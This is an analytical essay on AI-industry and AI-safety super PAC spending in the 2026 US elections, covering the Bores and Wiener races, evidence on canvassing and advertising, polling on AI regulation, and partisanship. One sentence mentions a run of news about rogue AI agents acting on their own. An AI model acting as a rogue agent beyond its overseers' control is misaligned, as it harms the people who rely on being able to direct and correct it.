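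By mid-February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against Bores, and Public First's Democratic committee was just starting to support him, with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the primary, opponents had spent about $8 million attacking Bores, and supporters had spent far more.

Published figures for the support for Bores vary with the date and the committees counted. Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reported more than $18 million, about $12 million of it from Public First's network. Leading the Future gave The New Republic a figure of $21 million for *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*. The best total from the available records is about $20 million. It consists of $15.03 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Federal Election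 Commission filings that Transformer had compiled by 1 December, $1.67 million that a smaller committee, Dream NYC (2026), had reported to the commission by 11 June, and $3.3 million spent by Chris Larsen. The total leaves out Bores's own campaign funds and some minor committees.

So Bores's outside supporters outspent Leading the Future by about two and a half to one. But Lasher also had $10 million from Bloomberg, according to Fortune (2026). Together with the money spent attacking Bores, that made about $18 million in Lasher's favour, close to what Bores had.

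Lasher won by 39.1% to 35.0% in early counts. The Information reported a gap of about 5,000 votes. Together, these figures imply a turnout of roughly 120,000, a third more than Neyman had assumed.

### What Bores's defeat meant

Leading the Future wanted to keep Bores out of Congress and to warn other legislators against regulating AI. Bores lost, but Leading the Future may not have caused his defeat. Lasher was the favourite and had the backing of the outgoing congressman and a billionaire. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that in March a poll by the other AI network, Public First, had Bores in the lead, while Leading the Future's poll did not.

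Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues that the attack helped Bores. He told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. But Bores had launched his campaign only weeks earlier, and little-known candidates in crowded fields normally poll badly at that stage. The $20 million of advertising supporting him must also explain some of his later rise.

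Still, the attacks gave Bores's campaign a useful argument. Tom Smith, who volunteered for him, published a friend's accounts of canvassing in the district. The friend met a woman who was unlikely to vote for Bores because of his job at Palantir and Anthropic's support for him. But the friend won people over fastest by telling them that one of Trump's biggest donors was funding the attacks, and about half a dozen said this settled their vote.

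The best evidence that the attack failed as a deterrent is how Leading the Future behaved afterwards. Its election-night statement did not mention Bores. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to run another negative campaign of that kind. That same week, the group announced $600,000 in support of a friendly Republican in Arizona. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't "crazy" to argue the group should have backed Bores, because Lasher supports a moratorium on data centres and could be worse for the industry.

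Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, thought people on the safety side, such as Brad Carson of Public First, were making excuses: "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." Carson called the result a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory". He argued that the race had shown how much money AI safety could raise, and that pressure from his network had pushed OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future.

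It is unclear whether the next legislator under attack could count on as much money as Bores attracted. Bores received 81% of what Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent on races by December. The next most, $1.62 million, went to Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. Manny Rutinel, who wrote a Colorado AI bill, had only $1 million in AI super PAC support a week before his primary, according to The Information. Leading the Future's $8 million also drew $15 million out of a rival network that had raised about $80 million by then, which is not obviously a bad trade for the industry.

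"Strategic victory" is therefore an overstatement. Deterrence looks weaker than it did in April, when Neyman's contacts described advisers warning members of Congress to avoid AI safety, but mostly because the industry seems reluctant to repeat the attack. Whether legislators introduce more or fewer strict AI bills in 2027 would be better evidence.

Bores's own view changed after he lost. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that before the vote he warned the spending would deter other lawmakers. In his concession speech, he told the "hell-bent" oligarchs that the example set that night was "not the one they intended". Neither statement is strong evidence, because he needed to alarm donors during the campaign and to reassure future candidates after his defeat.

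The policy effect of Bores's loss is the difference between having him and having Lasher in Congress, which is smaller than the difference between Bores and an industry ally. Neyman's estimate of how much Bores would improve Congress has to compare him with Lasher too. Lasher may well vote the same way as Bores would have on most AI bills, but the safety side lost a member who would likely have spent his time writing them.

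### Scott Wiener in San Francisco

Wiener had the longest political record of the three. He had been a city supervisor and then, from 2016, a state senator, and many Californians knew him for his housing laws before he wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. His opponent in November was another Democrat, the city supervisor Connie Chan, because California sends the top two primary candidates to the general election regardless of party. Nancy Pelosi, who was leaving the seat, endorsed Chan (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026).

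Chan conceded the day after the election, when Wiener led by 55.5% to 44.5% with votes still to count (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*). Wiener won even though Pelosi, his district's retiring member, had endorsed Chan, whereas Bores had lost to the candidate endorsed by Nadler, the retiring member in his district. Pelosi's endorsement was surely worth at least as much as Nadler's.

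AI money seems to have played a much smaller part in Wiener's race than in Bores's race in Manhattan. The Information reported that Public First had given money to support Wiener by June, but at that point the rival AI networks were opposing each other only in Bores's race. Jobs and Democracy PAC, which spent $15 million on Bores, reported no independent spending on Wiener.

The industry attacked Bores most heavily, even though Wiener's SB 1047 was stricter than Bores's bill. One explanation is that Wiener was harder to beat. Smith argues that groups like Leading the Future and Fairshake gain most by opposing underdogs, because politicians then blame the money for defeats that were likely anyway. If so, a long career in local politics helps a candidate win votes and also gives these groups less reason to attack.

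The candidates did better the longer they had held office, which fits the idea that a local record matters more than outside money, but three races are too few to establish it. Their opponents differed, Flynn ran before most voters knew about AI chatbots, and we can't know how the Manhattan primary would have gone without the $8 million or the $20 million. All three were Democrats, so their results don't show how a Republican would do. Wiener's win also doesn't show that voters wanted AI regulation, because he gave them many other reasons to support him.

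### What canvassing and advertising buy

Most people who join a campaign will canvass, by knocking on doors or stopping strangers on the street. Shortly before the New York primary, Smith estimated that a good canvasser gained Bores a third of a vote per hour and a weaker one a tenth. Canvassers' own estimates were closer to one vote per hour, which Smith lowered because some voters were only being polite and volunteers tended to be optimistic. About 250 extra votes would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point, so a good canvasser would need about 750 hours to do that.

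Neyman's model gave each vote a smaller effect. In October, gaining a percentage point took about 625 votes, and by April, after the race had tightened, it took a little over 400.

Smith thought a $3,500 donation would gain about four votes in the last weeks of the campaign, down from about 25 on launch day. A good canvasser could gain four votes in 12 hours, and a weaker one in 40. Smith still ranked giving money and persuading acquaintances to give first, messaging friends second, and canvassing third. Someone with many friends in the district could gain more than ten votes by messaging them for a few hours.

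These estimates don't fit together well. Smith believed the campaign paid its best canvassing leaders $30 an hour. At that wage, $3,500 would buy about 117 hours of canvassing, which would win 39 votes at the good rate and 12 at the weaker one, compared with four from an ordinary donation. Smith also believed that the campaign's spending was at least half as effective as the best available uses, and that extra canvassers would be nearly as productive as the first. If all this were true, the campaign should have moved its advertising budget into canvassing. Good canvassers may be hard to hire, but it's more likely that the estimate of a third of a vote per hour is too high.

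Field experiments are a better test, because they contact some voters at random and leave others alone. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 of them and concluded that the best estimate is that campaign contact and advertising have no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. Early contact sometimes had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded before election day. Smith's evidence had no comparison group, and the canvassers judged each voter at the end of the conversation, before any effect could fade. Smith's friend guessed that the woman who objected to Palantir had gone from a 10% to a 60% chance of voting for Bores after ten minutes, but nobody checked how she voted.

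Kalla and Broockman did find persuasive effects in primaries. Primary voters cannot choose by party, and many know almost nothing else about the candidates. Smith's friend also met a likely voter who had volunteered for Zohran Mamdani, New York's mayor, but knew nothing about the race. The effect of a conversation a few days before the vote also has less time to fade.

Canvassers can also get existing supporters to turn out, and the evidence for that is stronger. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, Alan Gerber and Donald Green found that an in-person visit raised turnout by about nine percentage points among the people canvassers reached, or one extra vote for every 11 conversations. Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects. Even at the New Haven rate, a canvasser would have to find and speak to nearly four of Bores's supporters every hour to reach Smith's figure.

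Advertising also works, at least briefly. In 2006 Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas let researchers randomise when and how heavily its television advertisements ran in different cities. The advertisements strongly shifted voters' preferences, but the effect mostly disappeared within a week. This favours spending late. Nearly three-quarters of the money for Bores came after the start of June, but Leading the Future doubled its spending in the same weeks, and the two sides' advertisements may have largely cancelled each other out.

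Smith's main example of effective advertising is the 2026 Democratic Senate primary in Iowa, where a super PAC spent about $10 million on Josh Turek, who had trailed by 15 points and won by about 25. Smith estimated a cost of $130 to $200 per net vote, which attributes nearly all of the change in the race to the super PAC. The rate does not apply to Manhattan. At $200 a vote, $20 million would have gained Bores 100,000 votes in a primary where only about 120,000 people voted.

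Volunteers could not easily have made up the difference either. Smith calculated that 100 motivated people canvassing eight hours a day for two weeks, which would be unprecedented for a congressional race, could gain Bores about 3,000 votes. He lost by about 5,000. But Smith also found that about 2% of open-seat congressional primaries are decided by 100 votes or fewer. In one of those, 25 volunteers working 40 hours each could close the gap even at the weaker rate of a tenth of a vote per hour.

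## Winning voters without making AI safety a party cause

People who canvass or advertise for a candidate also have to decide whether to talk to voters about AI, and what to say. Polls from the autumn of 2026 found that majorities in both parties wanted stricter AI rules, but they give much weaker evidence that many people vote on the issue.

### Support for regulation

In an early October Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, reported in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents wanted more regulation. Only 12% of all respondents wanted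 less.

Poll answers depend on what tradeoff the question mentions. *Trump and AI* (2026), an unsigned one-page release on an online sample of 1,007 likely voters, asked whether people put safety or innovation first. Most Democrats (80%), independents (77%) and Republicans (73%) chose safety, but the question mentioned no downside to either answer. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did mention a downside, and found that 86% of adults would make AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

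Voters are less willing to slow AI down if that means losing to China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether the country should slow down if that meant falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. The industry already uses the fear of losing to China to argue against state laws, so anyone campaigning among Republicans needs an answer to that argument.

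### Jobs, data centres and catastrophe

When pollsters ask, most Americans say they fear an AI catastrophe, but more of them worry about other harms. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. In the same poll, 62% worried AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, according to Taiwan's yam News in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). Quinnipiac found 73% of adults at least somewhat concerned about human survival. But when it asked them to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

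Navigator asked people for their top two concerns about AI, and 44% chose safety and security, ahead of the economy and society at 35% each. The safety and security category combined AI threatening humanity with cyberattacks, scams and weapons, so we can't tell how many people had extinction in mind. Navigator also grouped students failing to learn with fake content, which makes worry about children just as hard to isolate. It found that 46% of mothers were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29% of fathers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll by the group Seismic in which existential risk came last among AI concerns in every demographic.

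Data centres anger people more than AI models do and divide the parties more. The Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 69% of Democrats, 55% of independents and 43% of Republicans would limit their construction. The gap between the parties was 26 points, compared with 19 for regulation. It probably narrows when the data centre is nearby. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported from exit polls that most Republicans also opposed having one in their own community.

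### How much AI weighs in a vote

Those Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. This shows the difference between support and salience, which is how much an issue weighs in a voter's choice. Data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters in the CBS exit polls, but not the most important one.

Most Americans don't pick AI as a top issue, but the share who do is rising fast. Navigator asks people to pick the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025, 7% included AI, and in October 2026, 21% did, about the same as for crime or taxes. Inflation was at 61%, jobs and the economy at 44%, and health care at 41%. Much of the rise in concern about AI came after August, during a run of news about rogue AI agents, and it could fade with the news. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who warns of catastrophe, thinks AI is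 not most Americans' main concern and should not be, according to yam News.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Campaigns shouldn't assume this preference will decide votes, because someone can sincerely prefer such a candidate and still vote based on another issue, such as grocery prices.

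Campaigns pay for experiments on which messages win votes but usually keep the results private, so outsiders mostly have to infer what tested well from the ads campaigns air. Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the big technology companies, counted ads for its report *The AI Election* (2026) and found 125 Democratic campaigns using "tech accountability" messages between July and October. *The AI Election* argues that so many campaigns would not have paid to air the message unless it had tested well.

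That may be right about the message they used. But the count included any advertisement that mentioned data centres, Big Tech, surveillance or children's safety online, and the most common theme was that technology companies raise the cost of living or corrupt Washington. Very little of this concerns severe harm from advanced AI.

Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, reports that the two AI networks, Public First and Leading the Future, spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races on advertisements that largely left AI out. Leading the Future had obvious reasons to leave it out. Public First exists to promote AI safeguards, so it would presumably have mentioned them more if its research had shown that doing so was the best way to win votes.

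Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, is the main counterexample. He called AI the most important issue of the election, linked it to jobs and the cost of living, and proposed a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. He won, but many other Democrats won that night too, so his position on AI may not explain the result.

### The November 2026 results

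AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to Sataua (2026), *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost. The table combines Sataua's figures with those from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Republican | Main AI backer | Spending | Result |
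|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham | Leading the Future | $4.8 million | Lost by 4.4 points |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Rhett Marques | Public First (primary) | $0.96 million | Lost |
| Florida, 25th district | Scott Singer | Public First | $0.86 million | Lost by 5.1 points |
| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint | Leading the Future | $0.59 million | Conceded, 5.8 points behind |
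| North Carolina, 1st district | Laurie Buckhout | Leading the Future (primary) | $0.51 million | Conceded, 3.3 points behind |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts | Public First (primary) | $0.27 million | Won by 6.6 points |

The industry spent more in South Carolina than in any other competitive general election. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, attacked Graham over the money, calling her "Data Center Darline". The $4.8 million includes spending by Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centres. White counts nearly $4.1 million in AI money and notes that it also supported Graham in her primary runoff, so some may have helped her win the nomination.

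Republicans were losing everywhere, so the results don't show that AI money had become a liability for candidates. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes this partly to anger over data centres, but there are simpler explanations. Only 34% of voters in Quinnipiac's September poll approved of Trump's job performance. Most midterm voters in a survey covering all 50 states appeared exhausted and exasperated by him, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). About four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

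Other results that night suggest the same thing. Democrats took a Senate seat in Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000, so a Republican could lose a conservative state even where the industry spent little. Donors with no particular interest in AI did badly too. *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* (Gioino, 2026) lists the losing candidate Elon Musk backed in Texas and two billionaires who lost their own races.

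Two of the three Public First Republicans in the table also lost, although their backers wanted stronger AI rules. In Florida's 25th district, Public First supported the Republican, while Leading the Future spent about $260,000 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won. Judged only on AI policy, the industry won that race. Party explains the results in the table better than the candidates' positions on AI do.

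The same caution applies to the safety side's successes. Manny Rutinel, the sponsor of Colorado's AI bill, unseated a Republican congressman whom Public First had spent $600,000 opposing, but Rutinel might well have won without the money. In Ohio, exit polls by CBS News (2026) showed that opponents of local data centres voted for Sherrod Brown, but Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres anyway. A better test would compare Republicans who took AI money with similar Republicans who did not, to see whether those who took it lost more support.

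The ballot measures are stronger evidence, because voters could reject a data centre without voting against their party. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures. Places that hold such votes probably have organised opponents already, so national opinion may be less one-sided. Safety campaigners would also still have to make the case for audits of frontier models to people who voted against a data centre because of electricity bills.

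### How the industry changed tactics

The industry had started to pull back well before election day. The two networks put $50.7 million into primaries, but Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in the bank. Its general election spending finished at about $10 million, mostly in safe seats, and it had just over $20 million left.

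Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. That was before the November vote, so he was not reacting to the losses. OpenAI's president had by then backed away from a second donation to Leading the Future, so Altman also had reason to distance OpenAI from the super PAC.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that wants tighter campaign finance rules, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public hates data centres. Spending on safe seats is a sensible response to that hostility. A supporter who was already going to win will be in Congress to vote on preemption, and an opponent has little chance of turning the donation into a scandal. Fairshake also backed likely winners, but it punished opponents too, which costs more.

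Other groups instead put AI at the centre of their advertising. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation, criticised candidates of both parties over AI in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California. It spent $612,000 opposing one of them, Buckhout. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attacked only Republicans.

### Will electoral work make AI safety partisan?

AI safety's best-known candidates are Democrats, and federal records list the AI company employees who donated to their campaigns. Democrats also ran most of the ads against the technology industry. Tech Oversight's tally shows 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones, although its introduction puts the Democratic figure at over 130. The group wants Democrats to keep using the message in 2028.

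Members of Congress have already begun to divide over AI. *Newsweek* scored each of them from one (sceptic) to five (booster). Overall scores were mixed within both parties, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). Groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats.

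Voters could split by party on AI safety if their politicians do. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz found in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) that people often adopt the policies of politicians they already like, rather than choosing politicians for their policies. Climate change is the usual warning. In the late 1990s Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to tell Gallup that global warming had begun, but a decade later the share of Democrats who said so was more than 30 points higher. If AI safety divided the parties in the same way, safety laws would pass only when Democrats held power, and the next Republican government could repeal them.

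AI safety has not become a party cause yet. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy. Another 42% were not sure, so a large share had not taken a cue from him. Voters are also split on which party to trust on AI. Quinnipiac had Democrats ahead by 42% to 29% in late September, and Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also gave them a clear lead. But Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports a *New York Times*/Siena poll from the same month in which Republicans led by 42% to 40%, within the margin of error. AI was the only issue in that poll on which Republicans led.

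Republican politicians have not settled on a position either. Steve Bannon, Trump's populist ally, wants federal action on AI, and so does Bernie Sanders. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws is the most quoted sign of bipartisan agreement, but it makes the agreement look broader than it was. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was certain to fail.

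Trump has been inconsistent. In mid-September 2026 he raged online against "doomers". In early October he announced the voluntary accord with AI developers, which included independent audits but, as yam News notes, no consequences for a company that ignored it. Still, he would have had little reason to announce the accord if he had decided that AI safety was a Democratic cause.

AI safety seems at risk of becoming a party cause, but safety campaigners are a small part of the reason. Democrats advertised against data centres because voters dislike them, and would have done so even if nobody in AI safety had ever run for office. So staying out of elections would not keep AI out of party politics. But campaigners can influence whether rules for frontier models get bundled with everything else Democrats say about technology companies.

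### Three ways to limit the damage

Public First supports candidates from both parties. Besides the Republicans in the table, its side helped Carlos De La Cruz Jr., a Republican candidate in Texas who received more than $1 million from groups sceptical of AI. The drawback of this approach is clearest in Florida, where the network spent $857,000 trying to replace a Democrat with a Republican. Donors who want a Democratic House will object, and Democratic legislators who support AI regulation may wonder whether the network will try to unseat them next. Spending in primaries avoids most of this problem. Helping one Republican beat another in a safe seat does not change which party controls Congress, and the winner can argue for regulation to Republicans who would not listen to a Democrat.

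Only an organisation can balance its support in this way. A candidate has to choose a party, and so, in practice, do most staff.

Another option is to keep research groups out of campaigns to protect their reputation. When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts and 21% included AI companies. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that expert credibility and vague public support for regulation are the movement's best assets, and that a badly run popular campaign could ruin both.

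Separating research from campaigning means that the people who understand the technology best can't tell voters which candidate has the better policy. Outsiders also have to believe the separation is real, but researchers and campaigners in this field often share donors, employers and friends, and Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A research group that takes no part in elections may still look like part of Anthropic's political operation if its funders and former staff are prominent in one.

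Populists offer large numbers of supporters, which AI safety lacks. A march on Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, argues that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it joins constituencies that have power of their own. He expects larger protests to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, calls these issues "side roads" to the same destination.

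Leicht objects that a coalition could win a moratorium on data centres but trade away the rules for dangerous models, because most of its members had not asked for those rules. Populist language is also risky. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording.

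An alliance that included both Sanders's supporters and Bannon's would do more than any donation to show that AI safety belongs to neither party. But data centres, the issue that draws the largest crowds, also divide Republicans and Democrats in Congress the most. An alliance built mainly on that issue would probably attract far more Democrats than Republicans.
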